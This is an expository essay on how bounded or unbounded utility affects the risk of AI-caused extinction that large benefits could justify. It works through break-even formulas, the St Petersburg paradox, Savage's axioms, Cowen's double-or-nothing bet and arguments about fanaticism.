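# Bounded and unbounded utility in judging how much AI risk large benefits can justify

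## The choice between the status quo and a risky AI future

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may bring very large benefits, such as cures for disease, longer lives and faster economic growth. It may also bring human extinction, or some loss just as permanent. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to determine how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for these benefits, and their answers range from about 2% to well over 90%. Much depends on whether there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. If there is no limit, a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk, whereas a limit implies a maximum acceptable risk, though that maximum can be very high.

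The likelihood of the catastrophe is a separate question, on which informed people disagree enormously. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Individual estimates collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the AI industry is not on track to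 reduce the risk to "an acceptable level", though even a very good estimate of the risk would not determine what level is acceptable.

The simplest model of this choice has three outcomes. Catastrophe is extinction or an equally permanent loss. The status quo is the world carrying on without the new AI. Success is the world in which the AI arrives and all goes well. Declining the AI preserves the status quo, while accepting it leads to catastrophe with some probability *p* and success with probability 1 − *p*. People who agree that success is better than the status quo, and that catastrophe is worse, may still not know whether to accept the AI, because the decision also depends on how much better success is and how much worse catastrophe is.

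### Expected utility

The usual tool for this comparison is expected utility. The chooser gives each outcome a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the probability that a given act leads to the outcome, and adds up the results. The act with the highest total is the best one. In symbols, the expected utility of an act *A* is

EU(*A*) = Σ *P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) × *U*(*o*),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes *o*, *P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) is the probability of *o* if the chooser does *A*, and *U*(*o*) is its utility.

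The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but burdened with the umbrella scores 5, getting wet scores 0, and staying dry with free hands scores 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so the walker should leave it.

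So the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, not only their order. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which act ranks highest, so catastrophe can be set at 0 and the status quo at 1. The zero doesn't mean that extinction is a neutral event, any more than 0°C means that there is no heat. The only utility left to specify is that of success, here called *B*.

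That number is a utility, which measures how much weight success should carry in a gamble, and this can differ from how much good success would contain. Daniel Bernoulli showed in 1738 why the utility of money can likewise differ from the amount. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, so it pays 10,000 on average. A rich man can sensibly buy it, but a pauper can't, because the 9,000 ducats the pauper might lose matter more to him than the 11,000 he might gain.

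Utility can similarly differ from value, meaning how good an outcome is in itself. Someone may think that a future with ten times as many flourishing people is ten times as good as the present world. If its utility is also ten times as high, they should be willing to swap the present world for an 11% chance of that future and an 89% chance of extinction. Anyone who rejects the swap can deny that the future is ten times as good, or accept that it is but deny that utility rises in proportion to value.

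A lot of everyday reasoning about AI risk assumes that utility rises in proportion to the number of lives saved. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. This calculation gives each life equal weight, however many others are at stake. That may well be the right way to count lives, but it is a choice about utility rather than a matter of arithmetic.

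### The break-even risk

With catastrophe at 0, the status quo at 1 and success at *B*, the gamble has an expected utility of *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is just (1 − *p*)*B*. Declining it yields 1. The gamble is therefore worth taking when (1 − *p*)*B* > 1, or, rearranged, when

*p* < 1 − 1/*B*.

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which accepting and declining are equally good. An equivalent condition is *B* − 1 > *p*/(1 − *p*), where the left side is the gain from success relative to what catastrophe would destroy, and the right side is the odds of catastrophe.

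| Utility of success (*B*) | Gain over the status quo, as a share of what catastrophe would destroy | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% | about 5% |
| 1.2 | 20% | about 17% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 900% | 90% |
| 100 | 9,900% | 99% |

The break-even risk is alarmingly high even in the early rows, where the benefits are modest. If success is only twice as good as the status quo in utility, a 50% risk of everyone dying is a fair bet. As *B* grows, 1/*B* shrinks towards zero and the break-even risk approaches 100%, so if utility has no upper bound, a large enough benefit could justify any risk below 100%.

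Suppose then that utility has a ceiling, *M*. No success can be worth more than *M*, so the acceptable risk can never exceed 1 − 1/*M*. How much this limits the risk depends on how high the ceiling is. A ceiling of a million times the status quo still permits a risk of 99.9999%. Keeping the acceptable risk below 5% requires an *M* of about 1.05 or less, which means that the present world already has at least about 95% of the highest possible utility. In general, 1/*M* is the share of the maximum that the status quo has already reached, so the highest acceptable risk equals the share still missing. If expected utility is the right guide, a person who would never risk more than 1% for any benefit has to believe that the status quo is at least 99% of the way to the maximum.

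What we can learn from the formula also depends on what utility measures. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham meant pleasure or happiness. The philosopher John Broome means how good things objectively are. Most decision theorists today mean preference, including preferences between gambles. If *B* only records someone's preferences, then saying that *B* is 2 just means that this person would accept any risk up to 50%, so deriving the 50% from the 2 is circular. Avoiding this requires another basis for *B*, such as how people trade income or years of life against other risks, or an argument that utility must have a ceiling.

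### Faust, roulette and surgery

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, gave the break-even risk a nickname in *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023). He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as they have answers. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". In the formula, a break-even risk of 2% gives a *B* of about 1.02, so the gain from learning those answers would be about one-fiftieth the size of the loss from extinction.

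Some readers mistook the 2% for a forecast. Aaronson corrected this the following month in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He then gave an actual forecast of the same size, a chance of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity.

In Aaronson's definition, the only prize is knowledge. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses the term more broadly, for the highest probability of extinction by AI that a person finds acceptable. Only the broader use matches 1 − 1/*B*. Häggström gives no figure of his own, saying only that it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

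Others argue by analogy. Fortune (2026) quoted Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, condemning governments that let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy had made the same comparison in *Nautilus* in 2023, describing a game "with a live round in almost every chamber". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) says he thinks this analogy is misplaced and prefers to compare the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery.

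The disagreement is partly about *p*. A revolver with one round in six chambers kills about 17% of the time, and Hunt and Yampolskiy clearly think the risk from AI is far higher. But the analogies also differ in *B*. In ordinary Russian roulette, the player starts out healthy and wins nothing, so *B* is 1, the break-even risk is zero, and the game isn't worth playing at any odds. The heart patient is already dying, and surviving the operation means years of life instead of months. Two people could therefore agree that the risk from AI is exactly one in six and still disagree about whether to take it, because one has the healthy player in mind and the other the sick patient.

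Häggström's comparison is close to the roulette end. A drawbridge has started to lift, and a taxi driver asks the passenger and two close family members whether to try jumping it. Jumping it would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. To break even, the five minutes would have to be worth one ninety-ninth of everything the people in the car stand to lose, and nobody thinks they are. Häggström grants that a new AI model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but he holds that the harm at stake is still many orders of magnitude greater than the good. On his view, then, *B* is barely above 1. Defenders of the surgery comparison deny this, and the taxi example gives no independent reason to accept it.

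### Ordinary risks and minute ones

Decision theorists have written a great deal about gambles with probabilities of one in a trillion or less, but the AI gamble is not necessarily one of them. If an AI model had one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of ending civilization, Häggström wouldn't object to its release, since crossing a street is more dangerous. At one chance in a million, the expected death toll is eight billion times a millionth, or 8,000 people. He takes that figure seriously but won't rest the whole case on it, because multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss uncomfortably resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite heavenly reward outweighs all earthly losses.

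This worry about tiny probabilities does not apply at 5% or 15%. Surgeons and soldiers deal with risks of that size, and nobody needs a special theory to take a one-in-twenty chance seriously. Someone who ignores one-in-a-trillion chances on principle therefore still has to answer the question about AI.

The puzzles return at the far end of the table, but there the remote possibility is success. If *B* is a trillion, the gamble is worthwhile as long as the chance of success is above one in a trillion. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt that *B* can be so large, or that expected utility is the right guide at such extremes. It is much less clear that they have a reason to doubt the row where *B* is 2.

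### What the simple gamble leaves out

The status quo carries its own risk of catastrophe, which the three-outcome gamble leaves out. Even before AI entered the picture, Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at well over 2%, from causes such as nuclear war and runaway climate change. Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe without AI, and let 1 now be the value of a status quo that survives. Declining the gamble is then worth 1 − *q*. The break-even risk becomes 1 − (1 − *q*)/*B*, and *p* must now include every cause of catastrophe on the AI path. With *B* at 1.05, a background risk of 10% raises the break-even risk from about 5% to about 14%.

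The break-even calculation also assumes that the gamble happens only once. Häggström points out that a company that accepts a 2% risk for one model will presumably accept it for the next, and so will its competitors. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them is slightly less than half. A break-even risk for the whole venture therefore doesn't justify taking the same risk with each release.

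The formula treats *p* as known, but Christiano described his numbers as a way of stating subjective beliefs and did not claim they were precise or stable. They have since changed. By mid-November his figure for an AI takeover in the next year was about 10%, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). Strict expected utility handles such doubts by averaging, so someone torn evenly between 1% and 19% should act as if the risk were 10%. Not everyone accepts this averaging. The Stanford encyclopedia's companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it, along with unbounded value, risk aversion, and goods that resist comparison.

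Finally, the gamble has a single chooser, with one utility function, who must decide now or never. In reality, a handful of companies and governments make the decision, and the eight billion people who bear the result have hardly been consulted. The people deciding could also wait for the technology to become safer, rather than launch today or give up for good.

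## What it means for utility to be bounded, and why many think it must be

A utility function *U* is bounded above if there is some finite number *M* such that *U*(*o*) ≤ *M* for every possible outcome *o*, and bounded below if there is some finite number *m* such that *U*(*o*) ≥ *m* for every *o*. It is bounded if it is both. The same *M* has to work for all outcomes, so a function can give every outcome a finite utility and still be unbounded above, just as every whole number is finite but there is no largest one. No outcome has to reach the bound. If ever better outcomes have utilities of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, then utility is bounded above by 1 even though a better outcome is always possible.

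Changing the zero point or the unit can move a ceiling but can't create or remove one, so having a ceiling is a real feature of someone's preferences between gambles. With catastrophe at 0 and the status quo at 1, as before, a ceiling of *M* caps the acceptable risk at 1 − 1/*M*. A person with no ceiling would accept any odds for a big enough prize, an attitude philosophers call fanaticism.

### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

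Economists often work with a family of functions called CRRA, for "constant relative risk aversion". For consumption *c*, the formula is

*u*(*c*) = *c*<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ) if γ ≠ 1, and *u*(*c*) = ln *c* if γ = 1.

The number γ (gamma) sets how fast returns diminish. When consumption is *c*, one more unit adds about *c*<sup>−γ</sup> to utility. Doubling consumption therefore makes the next unit worth half as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. "Constant relative" means that a rich person and a poor person with the same γ would give up the same share of their consumption to avoid gambling, say, a tenth of it.

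| Utility of consumption *c*, from zero upwards | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: *c* (CRRA with γ = 0) | none | 0 |
| CRRA with γ = 0.5: 2√*c* | none | 0 |
| Logarithmic: ln *c* (CRRA with γ = 1) | none | none |
| CRRA with γ = 2: −1/*c* | 0 | none |
| Exponential: 1 − *e*<sup>−*c*</sup> | 1 | 0 |

All but the linear function have diminishing returns, but the square root and the logarithm still grow without limit. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, note that utility has a ceiling only if the extra utility from each further unit falls off quickly enough. In the CRRA family, this happens only when γ is greater than 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so utility has no ceiling if consumption can keep doubling. With γ = 2, going from 1 unit of consumption to 2 raises utility from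 −1 to −1/2, and all further consumption can add no more than another 1/2.

The logarithm does rise very slowly. Raising utility from 0 to 100 takes consumption of about 10<sup>43</sup> times the starting level. Someone who doubts that the universe could supply so much may treat logarithmic utility as limited in practice, but that limit depends on assumptions about physics and would change if they turned out to be wrong.

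None of these formulas assigns a utility to extinction. The ceiling of 0 at γ = 2 is on that function's own scale, and converting it into an *M* requires a separate judgement about how much worse extinction is than present life.

### The St Petersburg game

The oldest argument for a ceiling comes from a game of chance. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a version with dice in a letter of 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin in 1728. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The chance that the game ends on toss *n* is 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> and the prize is then 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> ducats, so each possible length of game contributes half a ducat to the average:

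1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + … = ∞.

If a gamble is worth its average payout, Paul should pay any price to play. But he has 31 chances in 32 of winning 16 ducats or less, and Nicolaus thought any reasonable man would gladly sell the chance for 20.

The game got its name because the St Petersburg academy published his cousin Daniel's answer. Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, in English 1954) proposes that a small gain adds utility in proportion to the gain divided by the person's current wealth, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. The game is then worth exactly 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing, about 3 to someone who owns ten, about 4 to someone who owns a hundred and about 6 to someone who owns a thousand. Only someone with an enormous fortune should pay 20 ducats to play.

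Cramer had proposed two similar solutions ten years earlier, in a letter that Bernoulli quotes. He first supposed that no sum above 2<sup>24</sup> ducats, about 17 million, would please him any more than 2<sup>24</sup> would. The first 24 tosses then contribute half a ducat each, and all the later ones together contribute 1, so the game is worth 13 ducats. But Cramer conceded that 100 million does give more satisfaction than 10 million, though not ten times as much. So he also tried making satisfaction proportional to the square root of the sum, which brought the value down to about 2.9 ducats. Both proposals give this particular game a finite value, but the first puts a ceiling on satisfaction, while the second, like Bernoulli's, has diminishing returns without a ceiling.

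In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that diminishing returns solve the problem only for this particular game. If utility is logarithmic, prizes that grow fast enough make the expected utility infinite again. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of prizes of $10<sup>2</sup>, $10<sup>4</sup>, $10<sup>8</sup>, $10<sup>16</sup> and so on, squaring each time. On a logarithmic scale these have utilities of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so each toss adds 1 to the expected utility and the total is infinite. For square-root utility, prizes that quadruple each time are enough. The same method works for every utility function without a ceiling, because some prize must have a utility of at least 2, another of at least 4, another of at least 8, and so on, and Peter can offer those. If utility has a ceiling of *M*, no game can have an expected utility above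 *M*.

The prizes don't have to be money either. The economist Robert Aumann suggested prizes such as entering a monastery, climbing a mountain or doing research that might have spectacular results. Each prize is finite, but the game as a whole has a higher expected utility than any of them. A winner would therefore always rather hand back the prize and play again, which is strange when the only reason to play is to win a prize.

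### What the axioms rule out

This oddity is the core of a formal proof that utility must be bounded. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out seven conditions on rational preferences between acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each way the world might be. Anyone who meets the conditions behaves as though they assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every consequence, and maximized expected utility. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn later proved that the conditions also imply that utility has both a ceiling and a floor.

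The first six conditions don't imply this. They yield expected utility for acts with finitely many possible consequences and are compatible with unbounded utility. Adding the seventh, known as P7, does imply it. Roughly, P7 requires that if one act is at least as good as every consequence another act might have, then it is at least as good as that other act.

Suppose that utility has no ceiling. Savage's sixth condition allows events to be divided as finely as one likes, so there are events with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Attach to them prizes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and call the resulting act *f*. This is a St Petersburg game, and it is better than any single consequence, because even a version cut off after enough tosses beats that consequence. Now let *g* be the same act with a better prize for heads on the first toss. By the same reasoning, *g* is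 better than any single consequence. So *f* is at least as good as everything that *g* might yield, and P7 makes *f* at least as good as *g*. It also makes *g* at least as good as *f*, so the two are equally good. But *g* gives a better prize half the time and an identical one otherwise, so by Savage's other conditions *g* is strictly better. This contradiction shows that utility must have a ceiling, and a mirror-image argument shows that it must have a floor.

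In 1970 the economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational person's utility should be bounded, because otherwise the St Petersburg paradox comes back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this through an axiom called continuity. Under this axiom, if *A* is worse than *B* and *B* is worse than *C*, some mixture of *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*. Let *C* be a St Petersburg game with unbounded prizes. Then a mixture with any chance of *C*, however small, is better than *B*, and a mixture with no chance of *C* is worse, so no mixture is exactly as good. The entry concludes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms also entail bounded utility. That is true only if the axioms cover lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes. If they cover only lotteries with finitely many prizes, a person who maximizes expected ducats satisfies all of them, even though that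 person's utility is unbounded.

A defender of unbounded utility therefore has to drop an assumption about which gambles the theory covers. Savage counted every assignment of consequences to states as an act that a rational person must be able to rank, including St Petersburg games. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) gives different axioms, which allow some gambles with infinitely many outcomes without forcing utility to be bounded. Every gamble in this framework has a finite expected utility. *Utility need not be bounded*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, revises Savage's own conditions to similar effect. It compares St Petersburg games to functions that have no integral, which mathematicians accept without demanding an integral for each. The essay also argues that deriving a bound from Savage's conditions is circular for anyone who chose those conditions because they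 produce one.

The charge of circularity seems right, since P7 looks innocent only until someone applies it to infinite games. But leaving those games out also creates a problem. Richard Jeffrey dismissed them, arguing that anyone who offers one is lying about the size of the bank. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that if a person gives the offer any chance of being genuine, even one in a trillion, then accepting it has infinite expected utility.

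Ranking the games anyway leads to another difficulty. Compare the original game with a second game that uses the same sequence of tosses but starts counting from toss two. The two games offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. If toss one is heads, the original game pays 1 ducat. If it is tails, the original pays twice what the second game pays. So if the second game pays *x*, the original pays 1 − *x* more half the time and *x* more the other half, an average of half a ducat more whatever *x* is. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that this kind of result is unavoidable in Bruno de Finetti's rival theory, which allows unbounded quantities. In that theory, coherent preferences must sometimes favour one of two gambles with identical odds and prizes, so probability and utility no longer determine which to choose.

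### Double or nothing with the world

A bet that the economist Tyler Cowen put to Sam Bankman-Fried in January 2022 is harder to dismiss as a puzzle about infinity, because each round has only two outcomes. Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX at the time, agreed with Cowen's description of him as a fairly pure utilitarian in Bentham's tradition. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Cowen asks whether such a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried says yes, and that he feels very strongly about it. Cowen then proposes a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth comes into existence somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asks whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

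Bankman-Fried assumed that the two Earths would be in universes that never interact, because otherwise people might have colonized the second planet eventually, and duplicating the Earth would not double the value. He also asked how anyone could know that the game really worked as described, but he agreed to play in the pure hypothetical. Cowen asked whether repeated play wouldn't "St. Petersburg paradox" him into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied, "Not necessarily. Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

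| Rounds played | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10<sup>30</sup> | about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 7.2 |

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. Ten rounds raise it by 22% and leave about one chance in 840 that anything survives. If utility is proportional to the number of Earths, the next round is always worth playing, so any plan to stop after a set number of rounds is worse than a plan to stop one round later. Yet never stopping destroys everything with probability 1. There is therefore no best plan, and a player who accepts every bet that raises expected utility follows the worst one. Bankman-Fried's second possibility, the enormously valuable existence, requires the player to stop at some point,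 but a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop.

A player with bounded utility does have a reason to stop. If having nothing left has a utility of 0 and one Earth has a utility of 1, a round is worth playing only if 0.51 times the utility of twice as many Earths is more than the utility of the present number. Each doubling therefore has to raise utility by at least 96%, which is impossible near a ceiling. For example, if the utility of *x* Earths is *Mx*/(*x* + *M* − 1), which is 1 for one Earth and rises towards *M*, the player accepts a round only while *x* is below (*M* − 1)/49. If the ceiling is less than 50 times the utility of one Earth, the player refuses even the first round. If the ceiling is 1,000, the player accepts up to five rounds and stops on reaching 32 Earths, but the chance of losing everything during those rounds is 96.5%.

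So a high ceiling protects less than one might hope. A player whose utility has no ceiling can still refuse Cowen's bet. If utility is the logarithm of one plus the number of Earths, doubling from one Earth to two raises it by only 58%, and the player declines. But Menger's trick works on this player too. If the prizes are three Earths instead of two, then 15, then 255, then 65,535, always with a 51% chance of winning, every round is worth taking. This can't continue indefinitely if utility is bounded, because once the player's present utility is more than 51% of the ceiling, no prize can justify another round. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, that point comes at about 1,040 Earths.

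### Unlimited goodness, limited weight

People may think utility has a ceiling for two different reasons. One is that outcomes can only get so good. On this view, a future a trillion times larger than a splendid one is hardly any better, because the smaller one already contains nearly everything worth having. Beckstead and Thomas cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for a classic statement of this view about very long lives, though they are sceptical of it. They find it even less plausible for other goods. If helping one person does a certain amount of good, helping *n* people equally seems to do *n* times as much, however large *n* is. They are most doubtful of the lower bound that Savage's theory requires, since additional years of misery do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

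The other reason is risk aversion. Utility need not rise in proportion to value, so it can level off towards a ceiling while value keeps growing. Beckstead and Thomas call this "pure" risk aversion because it is aversion to risk in goodness itself, not just in money or the number of lives.

The standard axioms of expected utility theory permit bounded utility. Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, imagines a person who cares only about saving lives, prefers saving more to saving fewer, and counts every life equally. The axioms require this person to maximize the average of some increasing function of lives saved, but they can choose a function that flattens out as sharply as they like. Tarsney sees both a benefit and a drawback in this freedom. It lets the person turn down long-shot bets on astronomical numbers of lives, but it also lets them prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 lives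 to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Some philosophers think that rational people must instead maximize expected value itself, in which case utility is bounded only if there is a limit to how good outcomes can be.

The same is true in Lara Buchak's theory of risk, the best-known alternative to expected utility. Buchak represents caution by shrinking the probabilities of good outcomes without changing their utilities. If a player squares the chance of winning, as in one of Buchak's examples, the 51% in Cowen's bet counts as 26%, and a second Earth is no longer enough to justify the bet, though four Earths would be. However cautious the player is, a large enough prize still justifies the bet unless utility has a ceiling for some other reason.

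The two views can differ even about choices that involve no risk, such as how much the people alive now should give up to guarantee that the future contains a trillion flourishing worlds instead of a thousand. The answer is very little if goodness itself is bounded and a thousand worlds nearly reach the limit, but it could be a great deal if goodness is unlimited and only its weight in gambles is bounded.

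Someone who would never accept more than a 5% risk of extinction puts the present world at 95% or more of the highest possible utility. If the ceiling is on goodness, they have to believe that a world with this much poverty and disease is nearly as good as any could be. If the ceiling comes from their attitude to risk, they can agree that the future might be a million times better than the present, but they have to defend turning down a 94% chance of that future to avoid a 6% risk of extinction.

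## Fanaticism: whether a large enough prize outweighs any odds

Someone whose utility has no ceiling doesn't have to defend turning down a 94% chance of a vastly better future, but does have to defend fanaticism, the willingness to accept any odds for a big enough prize. More exactly, a fanatic holds that for any good *x*, however large, and any probability ε above zero, however small, there is some finite prize *y* such that a chance ε of *y*, with nothing otherwise, is better than *x* for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.

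An expected utility maximizer is a fanatic exactly when their utility has no ceiling. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, a chance ε of *y* has an expected utility of ε × *U*(*y*), which is greater than the utility of a sure *x* whenever *U*(*y*) is greater than *U*(*x*)/ε. If utility has no ceiling, some prize is that good, however small ε is. If utility has a ceiling of *M*, the gamble is worth at most ε*M*, so no prize justifies giving up *x* for a chance smaller than *U*(*x*)/*M*. With a ceiling 1,000 times as high as the utility of the status quo, for example, no prize could justify giving up the status quo for a chance below one in a thousand.

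In the AI gamble, getting nothing means catastrophe, *x* is the status quo, and ε is the chance that all goes well. A fanatic therefore has to accept that any chance of extinction short of 100%, even 99.9999%, would be worth taking if the AI future were good enough. But a fanatic can doubt that AI will bring such a future. One who thinks success would be only twice as good as the present, in utility, will still refuse any risk above 50%.

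The definition of fanaticism in Wilkinson (2022), *In Defense of Fanaticism*, covers every fallback outcome, whether it contains billions of happy lives or none. Someone who would gamble a donation on a long shot, but never the world, is therefore not a fanatic in this sense. Wilkinson's main example does involve a donation. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Even if that chance is one in 10<sup>100</sup>, maximizing expected value favours the research.

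Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) gives an example closer to the AI gamble. Humanity can either have a very good future for certain, with hundreds of millions of years of prosperity, justice and happiness, or take a one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of something even better. If it takes the gamble and loses, all life on Earth ends at once. A fanatic must choose the gamble if the better future is good enough. Most people find that very hard to accept, and Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes such verdicts as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory.

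### The devil's deals

It is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. Beckstead and Thomas show this with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the chance by 0.1%. The person accepts 50,000 swaps.

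| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 99.0% |
| 100 | 10<sup>100</sup> | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Each swap seems worth taking, but together they exchange a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. The obvious response is that the person should have stopped earlier. *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out that ten billion years were available with a better than 99% chance. But anyone who stops there has to explain why a hundred billion years were not worth another 0.1% of risk.

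A ceiling on utility offers an explanation, because a swap is worth making only if it raises the utility of the prize by slightly more than 0.1%, which is impossible near the ceiling. Suppose a person's utility follows the formula from the double-or-nothing game, *Mx*/(*x* + *M* − 1), where *x* is years of life and the ceiling *M* is 1,000 times the utility of one year. This person makes six swaps and stops at a million years, with a 99.4% chance of getting them. They then refuse every offer that adds 0.1% to the risk, even if the prize is 10<sup>50,000</sup> years. This is timidity, the view that sometimes no increase in the size of a good can make up for a slight fall in the chance of getting it.

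Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory is fanatical, timid or non-transitive. If a theory is not timid, there is some slight proportional fall in the chance of a prize, say 0.1%, that a big enough increase in the prize always makes up for. So for any good *x*, there must be a prize *x*<sub>1</sub> such that a 99.9% chance of *x*<sub>1</sub> is better than *x* for certain. There must then be a prize *x*<sub>2</sub> such that a 0.999<sup>2</sup> chance of *x*<sub>2</sub> is better still, and so on. Since 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> eventually falls below any positive number, a finite number of steps leads to a chance ε of some enormous but finite prize, however small ε is. (The last step can be shorter, so that the chance comes to exactly ε.) If "better than" is transitive, meaning that whenever *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, *A* is better than *C*, then this final gamble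 is better than *x* for certain, which makes the theory fanatical.

The proof does not rely on expected utility theory, so rejecting that theory does not avoid the conclusion. The proof also applies to AI if the ticket is human survival and the prize is the quality of the future. Suppose a person thinks it reasonable, at every level of risk, to accept another 0.1% risk of extinction for large enough benefits. If their preferences are transitive, they are committed to accepting any risk of extinction for large enough benefits.

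Few philosophers want to give up transitivity. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before it, but the first ticket to the last, would pay the devil to exchange the last ticket for the first, and would then be willing to go through the same trades again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity either, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take rejecting it more seriously. Anyone who keeps transitivity must choose between fanaticism and timidity.

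### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson defends fanaticism without assuming that people should maximize expected value. Wilkinson gives little weight to the most common objection, that fanaticism seems absurd, because people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These are clearly mistakes, and they matter for anyone judging a 1% risk of extinction. But a chance of one in a googol is far smaller than one in a hundred, and treating it as zero is a much smaller mistake, if it is a mistake at all.

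The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, so they can't rely on rare wins to make up for frequent losses. Wilkinson replies that moral decisions involve a great many people, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed. That reply is reasonable for charitable donations but bad for extinction, because a single loss leaves nobody on Earth to take the next gamble.

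Wilkinson's first positive argument resembles the devil's deals. It assumes transitivity and Minimal Trade-Offs, the premise that for some fixed fraction *r* below 1, multiplying the chance of any prize by *r* is worthwhile if the prize is enlarged enough. An opponent can deny Minimal Trade-Offs. Wilkinson concedes that the only obvious drawback of doing so is that it is counterintuitive, and that some readers may find it less counterintuitive than fanaticism.

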